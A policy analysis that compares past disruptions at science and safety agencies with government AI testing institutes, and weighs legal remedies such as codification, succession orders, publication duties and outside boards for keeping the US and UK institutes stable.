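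The Chemical Safety Board's investigations had slowed badly. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Special Review of the U.S. Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board Capabilities* (2022) found that the board had completed one investigation in 2020, three in 2021 and three by early September 2022, according to Insurance Journal. At least 17 were still open, The Independent reported. Closing them at the average pace of 2020 and 2021 would have taken more than eight years, even with no new accidents.

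The inspector general found that the board could not fully use the money Congress had given it, partly because so many important staff jobs were vacant, so money was not the main obstacle. The US centre is shorter of money, but in both cases a bigger budget would help only if somebody could use it to hire people.

The missing members may explain part of the backlog, because board members oversee the reports, but not all of it. The board had serious problems under a permanent chair, well before it shrank to one member. A 2016 audit found that morale was low and that the board had investigated only one of 27 fatal chemical accidents in the year to September 2015. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *Chemicals* (2016), which reproduces a news report on the audit, dates the decline to a five-year period largely under one chairman, Rafael Moure-Eraso.

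The board remained unsettled after new members arrived in 2022. Lemos resigned that summer amid criticism of her spending and disputes with her colleagues. The inspector general listed leadership disputes and poor internal reviews among the causes of the board's difficulties. Owens, who took over temporarily, and Johnson acknowledged that there was much to do. They said they were hiring investigators and had simplified the review of reports, according to Safety+Health's *EPA Inspector General report points out problems at Chemical Safety Board*.

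The recovery in membership did not last. The board had three confirmed members in December 2023, according to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *FY 2024 U.S. Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board Management Challenges* (2023). It has had only two since July 2025, according to AIHA's *Lack of Full Board Presents Operational Challenges for CSB* (2026). Both members' terms expire in February 2027, according to Safety+Health's *Inspector general says vacant seats may hinder Chemical Safety Board's effectiveness*. Unless the president and Senate act before then, the board could have no members.

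### The four cases compared

| Body | What was empty or moved | The work | Trust | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Bureau of Standards, 1953 | Director forced out, then kept on without authority, for five months in all | Battery tests continued; department banned their publication | Scientists rallied to the bureau; regulators gave its findings less weight | Director reinstated; 2,000 staff transferred to the armed forces |
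| White House science office, 2017–19 | No confirmed director for 712 days | Staff fell to about a third; some strategies continued; outside council inactive | Little direct evidence; scientists welcomed the nominee | Director confirmed, without the title of presidential assistant |
| Canada's national science advisor, 2006–08 | Adviser moved from the prime minister's department to the industry ministry | Government stopped asking for advice | Adviser lost access, which had been poor before | Office abolished; new post created in 2017 |
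| Chemical Safety Board, 2020–22 | Four of five seats empty | One investigation completed in 2020; at least 17 open in September 2022 | Repeated critical audits; chair resigned amid disputes | Two members joined; three by December 2023, two again since July 2025 |

The harm seems to depend more on what the missing or displaced person did for the organisation than on the length of the gap. NIST did well for fifteen months in 2021–22 because its scientists could run experiments without a director. Canada's adviser lost his influence while still in his post. An adviser who works mainly by talking to the prime minister has little to do once those conversations stop.

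An AI institute's testers resemble NIST's scientists and can keep working as long as they have models and computers. The institute's influence on release decisions is closer to Carty's, because it depends on whether a powerful official will listen. This fits the US centre's small part in the government's 2026 decisions about models.

### What carries over to AI institutes

Age is an obvious difference. By 1953 the bureau had existed for more than half a century, and generations of scientists and manufacturers had relied on its measurements. The US centre is three years old, closer in age to Canada's office, which lasted only four years. Fewer outsiders have built their work around a young body, so fewer lose anything when a government weakens it.

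The older American bodies also had a stronger legal position, because Congress had established the bureau, the science office and the safety board by statute. All three survived. Canada's office rested on a prime minister's decision, so the next government could close it without a vote in Parliament. President Ford had Congress write the science office into law partly because President Nixon had abolished its predecessor in 1973. But a statute did not guarantee staff or influence. For well over a year, the safety board had only one of the five members the law provided for.

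Outside defenders would be harder to organise for the US centre than they were for Astin. Astin was a respected career scientist, the secretary gave his reasons in public, and the test result behind the dispute was easy to explain. Within six weeks Astin spoke to about 500 physicists about the bureau's values. Chris Fall's departure from the US centre went unexplained, and news of the order to stop publishing came from unnamed officials, so people who wanted to object could not be sure what had happened or who was responsible.

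AI testers today have only some of the bargaining power that the bureau's staff had in 1953. Industry was offering the bureau's weapons scientists very high salaries, and AI testers have similar opportunities. But a threat to resign works only if the government wants the work to continue. Eisenhower's administration needed the missiles that the bureau's scientists were working on, while an administration that would prefer fewer published evaluations might accept the resignations.

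Ritchie's company opposed the bureau, so its interests were clearly different from those of the bureau's supporters. The interests of AI companies are harder to separate from those of an institute's supporters. OpenAI's support for the US centre is useful in a budget debate, but it would be much less convincing in a dispute over whether officials had softened a report on an OpenAI model. An equivalent of the National Academy, with no product of its own, would be a more credible defender of the centre.

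Such a body would also need access to the evidence. In 1953, anyone could buy AD-X2 and repeat the bureau's experiment, and the Academy could go through the test records, so scientists could largely settle the dispute on their own. Many of an AI institute's most important tests use unreleased models under confidential agreements, and an outside panel could review them only if the companies and the government gave it access.

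NIST's practice of having career deputies take over is easier to imitate. It requires only a senior scientist who already oversees the research and can step in the same day, with no public campaign. The UK institute had people who roughly fit this description in 2025, but it chose an outsider as interim director. A small institute has fewer candidates, and losing its chief scientist to management for fifteen months would hurt it more than it would hurt an agency of several thousand people.

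Delay is more damaging for AI institutes than for any of these older bodies because the field moves so quickly. The dispute over AD-X2 lasted five years before the Academy's report, and the powder stayed much the same throughout. A late report on a chemical accident can still help factories that use similar equipment. But Z.ai released GLM-5.3 about two months after GLM-5.2, so after a pause as long as Astin's five months, an evaluation could describe a model that many users have already replaced. This speed would also make recovery simpler in one respect, because an AI institute that resumed publishing could skip most of the models it had missed and start with the newest, while the safety board had to work through its old accidents.

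## Which arrangements would keep an AI institute steady?

Governments can protect an AI institute fairly well against an abrupt transfer, an empty top post or an order not to publish, though each calls for a different rule. Stopping politicians from removing the institute's head is much harder, and the US Supreme Court made it harder still in June 2026. The main US bill would guard against transfers, but it includes no fixed term for the director, no named deputy and no duty to publish test results.

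### Seven remedies against four failures

Between them, the American and British institutes have had all four failures. The US centre has had two vacancies, lost Collin Burns, reportedly because of his former employer, and been ordered to stop publishing. A new British prime minister moved the UK institute to another department within days of taking office.

In the table, codification means writing an institute's existence, duties and powers into a statute. A succession order lists in advance who takes over when the head leaves. Legal duties are tasks, such as issuing licences, that companies or other agencies need the institute to perform. The ratings are judgements based on the cases, because governments have tried few of these remedies on AI institutes.

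| Remedy | Post left empty | Head removed for political reasons | Order not to publish | Abrupt transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codification | Weak: a deadline is hard to enforce | None, unless the law restricts dismissal | None, unless the law requires publication | Strong: a formal move needs a new law |
| Fixed term | Some: everyone knows when to start recruiting | Weak in the US | Weak | None |
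| Named deputy and succession order | Strong for daily work | Limits the disruption | None | None |
| Publication rule | None | Weak: makes the motive easier to see | Strong, if it is in a statute | Some, if it moves with the institute |
| Multi-year money | Some: an acting head inherits a budget | None | None | Some, if the law ties the money to the host |
| Outside board | Some: it can press for an appointment | Some: it can object in public | Some: it can ask why reports stopped | Some: it can demand reasons |
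| Legal duties that others rely on | Some: companies want decisions | Weak | Strong for the reports a law requires | Some: a move disrupts other people's work |

### What a statute fixes and what it leaves to the executive

FedScoop has pointed out that Congress has not formally authorised the US centre. A commerce secretary created it, and a later one could close or move it without asking anyone outside the executive branch.

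The AI Security and Innovation Act would establish the US AI institute in law. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would give the commerce secretary 60 days to set it up within NIST as the "Center for AI Security and Innovation", its fourth name. The law would list the centre's duties, including testing American and foreign models and making voluntary agreements with developers. A later secretary could not formally abolish the centre or move it out of NIST unless Congress changed the law.

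Keeping the director's post filled would still depend largely on the executive. The bill would give the secretary three months to appoint a director, but it sets no penalty for missing that deadline and no separate deadline for replacing a director who leaves. A seat created by law can stay empty, as four of the five on the Chemical Safety Board did.

The bill also would not have prevented the White House's growing role in 2026, because the centre stayed within NIST throughout. A law that places an office there doesn't stop its staff from dealing directly with White House officials.

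The bill would give the centre some influence without a transfer. The White House would have to include the director in any interagency process it convened on AI policy, and the director could send assessments straight to the National Security Council and the White House science office. However, both channels belong to the director, so during a vacancy the centre would depend on an acting head to use them. For Arvind Raman, that would have meant attending more meetings while also running NIST.

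The protection would also end when the law expired, five years after enactment. The centre would then depend on the secretary's support again unless Congress renewed the law.

### Money in the bill

The bill would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032, twice what Congress provided in 2026. Congress would still have to appropriate the money in a separate law. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, called the $20 million "insufficient". He proposed an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it. According to Transformer, a House rule prevented the bill from exceeding a ceiling set by the appropriations committee.

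Obernolte also withdrew a proposal to lift a limit on hiring. The bill lets the secretary appoint up to 15 technical experts outside normal pay rules, which is probably too few for the centre to compete with AI companies in several specialities at once. Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat, withdrew an amendment on appropriations and the repayment of loans, according to the House Science Committee. Her amendment may have concerned the $10 million the centre received from a government technology fund.

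### The other US bills

Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan had published a much larger plan on 2 June. Their discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), would place the centre in the Commerce Department without naming NIST as its home. The centre would license private organisations to audit AI developers and could refer violations to the attorney general.

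Transformer reported that the draft had little chance of passing in this Congress because it would have overridden more state laws than most Democrats would accept. Its sponsors then turned to narrower bills. On 23 July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would give licensing to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security.

| | AI Security and Innovation Act | Great American AI Act (draft) | FRONTIER Act |
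|---|---|---|---|
| Home | NIST | Commerce, with NIST not named | New under secretary in Commerce |
| Authorised money | $20 million a year, 2027–2032 | $100 million a year, 2027–2029, plus fees | None, apart from limited fees |
| Who appoints the head | Commerce secretary | Commerce secretary | Commerce secretary |
| Expiry | Five years after enactment | Three years after enactment | None in the sponsor's summary |
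| Last known step | Committee approval, 25 June 2026 | Discussion draft, 2 June 2026 | Referred to committees, 23 July 2026 |

The FRONTIER Act could leave the US centre with less to do. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the bill never mentions the centre and creates the under secretary's post in one line of its definitions. The bill gives the new office no special hiring power or budget. The under secretary would still have to write several sets of rules within 180 days of the bill becoming law, so a slow appointment would use up much of that time. If Congress also passed the AI Security and Innovation Act, one Commerce office would test models and another would oversee their developers, with no stated duty to work together.

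No floor vote on any of these bills is known as of early December 2026. The House Science Committee approved the AI Security and Innovation Act by 29 votes to none, but AIP's bill tracker entry, *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), lists no later action. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists that bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Bills not enacted when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

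### What a Democratic Senate may change

Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, is in line to chair it when Democrats take control in January. In February she and three other senators, two of them Republicans, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), which would write the centre into law. The committee passed an earlier version by voice vote in 2024, MeriTalk reported. In October she also published a framework for dealing with catastrophic risks from AI, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

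As chair, Cantwell could schedule a vote on codification. She could also hold hearings on the centre's vacancy and the order to stop publishing, and these may do more in the short term than a bill. Ted Budd and Ro Khanna could only write letters, whereas a committee can call witnesses and, if necessary, subpoena documents.

Most Senate bills need 60 votes to proceed, so a new law would still need Republican support, and Trump could veto it. In September, LaCasse relayed a report that the Democrat Amy Klobuchar was negotiating an AI safety bill with the Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune (*Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). The change of control gives Democrats more say over that bill's contents. It may also slow the confirmation of a new NIST director if Raman leaves.

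### Fixed terms and the power to dismiss

A fixed term can keep a director in office past an election and makes clear when to start looking for a successor. In David Lewis's study of federal programmes, those whose heads served fixed terms scored higher than others. But a fixed term protects a director from dismissal only if the law also limits the reasons for removing them.

The US commissioner of labour statistics serves a term without that protection. On 1 August 2025 President Trump ordered the dismissal of Erika McEntarfer, hours after her bureau reported weak job growth and cut its estimates for the previous two months by 258,000 jobs. He accused her of rigging the figures but gave no evidence. The Senate had confirmed her in January 2024 for a term that the statute sets at four years "unless sooner removed".

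A 1914 law had given members of the Federal Trade Commission stronger protection by letting presidents remove them only for reasons such as neglect of duty. Trump dismissed one member, Rebecca Slaughter, without such a reason in March 2025, and she sued. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for Trump in *Trump v. Slaughter*, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026).

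The ruling overturned a 1935 precedent and allows presidents to dismiss the heads of most independent regulatory agencies at will, according to DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026). A separate decision that day favored the Federal Reserve. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) describes it as a narrow finding that the administration had not let a Fed official argue her case before dismissing her.

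If Congress turned the US centre into an independent agency, the courts would therefore probably strike down a rule that its head could be dismissed only for misconduct. The law is less clear for a director who remains a subordinate official within NIST. In *United States v. Perkins* (1886), the Supreme Court let Congress restrict the dismissal of an officer whom a department head had appointed. It is uncertain whether today's court would extend that ruling to the head of an AI centre. Neither the AI Security and Innovation Act nor the Great American draft would test the question, because neither gives the director a fixed term or any protection from dismissal.

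Congress could instead require written reasons before a dismissal. It already requires 30 days' notice for inspectors general, who audit federal agencies. Trump dismissed more than a dozen of them in January 2025 without that notice. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the officials. If the administration obeyed it, a notice rule would make an unexplained departure like Chris Fall's harder to repeat.

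### What kept the labour statistics coming

The Bureau of Labor Statistics was much better prepared to lose its leader than the US centre was. When the president, angry about a report, dismissed Commissioner McEntarfer, deputy commissioner William Wiatrowski took over at once. The bureau published its next inflation and employment reports on the dates it had announced before her dismissal.

Another agency's legal duty also helped the bureau in October 2025, when a lapse in funding shut down much of the federal government. The bureau stopped publishing but called staff back to finish the September inflation report, because the Social Security Administration needed that figure to set the next year's pension increase, as the law requires. The bureau never published a full inflation report for October, which was not needed for any such deadline.

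An AI institute has no equivalent of the pension increase, but Congress could create one. Under the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers would have to hire government-licensed auditors. An auditor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to report it to the commerce secretary, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The secretary could then restrict the model, but would have to make a written finding and defend it if the developer asked for a hearing. Officials who may have to defend a decision before a judge have a strong reason to keep good testers and listen to them.

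Legal duties also make a vacancy more harmful. If nobody is in post to license auditors, companies may be unable to comply with the law. They would probably press the department to appoint someone, though some might prefer the delay. Companies may also be less willing to volunteer information to a testing body that has a role in enforcement. The AI Security and Innovation Act addresses that risk by banning governments from using what a company shares with the centre to regulate that company.

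### A deputy and a duty to publish

The easiest remedy is to appoint a deputy. Without any new law, the commerce secretary could name one for the US centre, on the model of NIST's career deputies, and publish a succession order. The order may need to list two successors. According to the LessWrong post on the FRONTIER Act, written soon after Fall left, Paul Christiano, the centre's head of AI safety, had recently left too.

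The law needs to require publication, because an official who wants to stop reports can also suspend a voluntary policy. The AI Security and Innovation Act is weak on this point because it provides only that the director "may" publish evaluations. That would at least give the decision to the director instead of a White House official, but the secretary could still dismiss a director who refused to cooperate. An earlier text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), required the director to publish standards and guidance. The committee's version dropped that duty six days later but added a requirement that the centre's publications follow NIST's internal review procedures where practicable.

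The bill also prevents the centre from publishing information that a company has supplied unless the company agrees. Developers would share much less without a promise like this. But a company that disliked a finding could argue that the report revealed information it had supplied. The rule could also reinforce the centre's current focus on Chinese models, because the centre needs no help from a Chinese company to test a model that anyone can download.

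A stronger rule could require a public summary of each evaluation within, say, 90 days of a model's release. An official who wanted to withhold a summary would have to sign a statement of the reasons and send it to the relevant committees of Congress, in classified form if necessary. The rule would still allow officials to keep a dangerous cyber technique secret. But had it been in force at the time of the June order, senators would have known who had stopped the reports and why, without relying on a newspaper's unnamed sources.

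### Longer budgets and outside boards

Of the bills, the Great American draft has the most generous funding terms. The centre could keep any unspent part of its $100 million a year, and it could charge fees to auditors and large developers and spend the proceeds without waiting for Congress to release them. An acting head could then continue a two-year project without first having to win a new budget. But an institute that depends on a few companies for its income may hesitate to offend them. Money also can't replace leadership, as the Chemical Safety Board found when it had funds but too few people to use them.

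An outside board could speak up when the institute's staff cannot. The National Academy of Sciences did this for the Bureau of Standards in 1953, and had influence because the commerce secretary needed its cooperation. A board for an AI institute would be most useful if scientific bodies chose some of its members and it could see confidential reports. It should advise the institute rather than run it, because a governing board can also lose its members, and after *Slaughter* a president could probably dismiss members who exercised executive power.

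### Where should the US centre sit?

The best argument for keeping the centre inside NIST is that people have reason to trust NIST's measurements. The centre's reports can go through the same internal review as other NIST research, and its staff work beside measurement scientists whose careers don't depend on AI policy. Foreign institutes and companies may also find it easier to work with a standards agency than with a political office. However, being inside NIST did not protect the centre from the order to stop publishing.

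Moving the centre from NIST to another part of Commerce would give it more authority. Transformer, citing Politico, listed those who weighed in when the White House first responded to Anthropic's Mythos. The list included the commerce secretary and Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary responsible for export controls, but not Fall. A director who ranked alongside Kessler might have weighed in too. But Commerce exists to promote economic growth, which can conflict with warning about a profitable American product. NIST is also part of Commerce, though its scientific procedures give the centre some distance from that aim.

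One argument for putting the centre in the White House, ABC News reports, is that working closer to Trump could bring it more prominence and perhaps more funding. The experiences of the UK institute, which moved closer to the prime minister, and of Canada's science adviser, who moved further away, offer some support for this. But Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would carry out policy on such powerful technology. White House staff also tend to leave with the president, so a centre there could lose much of its knowledge every four or eight years.

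Some lawmakers have considered placing the institute in the Department of Energy, State or War, the last being the administration's name for the Defense Department. Energy has national-security laboratories and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, and it would be the easiest place to test a model's knowledge of nuclear weapons. State has diplomats who could negotiate with other countries, while War understands military uses of AI. Such a move would probably make the institute less open, because more results would be classified and foreign partners would see fewer of them. War's dispute with Anthropic would also make it an awkward place for an institute that relies on companies' consent to test their models.

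NIST has the strongest case for housing the centre as long as the centre mainly produces test results that others need to believe. The guaranteed place in White House discussions would address the biggest weakness of that arrangement. If Congress gave the centre power to license auditors or restrict models, the case for a separate Commerce agency would be stronger, since those decisions need an official with authority over companies. Transformer did not expect any move soon. The AI Security and Innovation Act lets the secretary study a transfer within Commerce, but does not require it.

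### A statute for the UK institute

Britain has discussed a statutory basis for its institute since 2024. In November of that year Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said the government would legislate to make companies' voluntary testing agreements binding. He also planned to turn the institute into an arm's-length body, which has its own management and some independence from ministers. The institute was still part of a ministry in July 2026, so Andy Burnham could move it by announcement.

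Binding agreements would deal with the biggest threat to the institute, the loss of access to unreleased models. Arm's-length status would reduce the threat from ministers, who could no longer move the institute so easily or give its staff daily instructions. But its directors might also lose the close access to the prime minister that they gained in 2026.

The Office for Budget Responsibility checks the British government's economic plans. A 2011 law requires it to publish its forecasts, and the chancellor needs the consent of a committee of MPs to appoint or dismiss its chair. A similar law for the AI institute would address three of the four failures reasonably well, but the chair's post could still stay empty while ministers and MPs disagreed. A government with a majority in Parliament could also repeal the law.

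Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, has twice introduced a bill to create a separate AI Authority, which would coordinate existing regulators. This would add a legal body to British AI policy but would not necessarily make the testers' position more secure.

### The case for staying flexible

The argument against fixing these arrangements in law is that nobody knows what an AI institute will need to do in three years. British ministers could set up their taskforce quickly, and later change its name, priorities and home, because they did not have to wait for Parliament. Even Obernolte, who supports codification, said in June that it was not yet possible to know how much money or how many experts the US centre needed.

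A badly chosen definition could leave dangerous models outside the law. The FRONTIER Act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The under secretary could raise that threshold but, according to the LessWrong post, could not lower it. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, officials would have to ask Congress for a new law while those models were already in use.

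The best approach is to set the institute's procedures in law and leave its scientific work flexible. The AI Security and Innovation Act does this in part by letting officials define, and later update, which AI systems the centre covers. A succession order or a duty to explain why a report is secret would work equally well for whatever models exist in 2030. Congress could also permit transfers of the institute but require 90 days' notice and a published explanation first, which would slow bad decisions.

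Expiry dates are another compromise, since they force Congress to review the law. The three years in the Great American draft is short, though. The centre can extend appointments for up to four years, so a scientist who joined when the draft became law could still be in the job after the law had expired.

Waiting also has risks. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that legislation may come in bursts, and that little may happen until an accident or a frightening new capability makes lawmakers suddenly want to strengthen the centre. Politicians who keep everything flexible until then may have to write the permanent rules in a few weeks, with less time to notice a threshold that officials can only raise.
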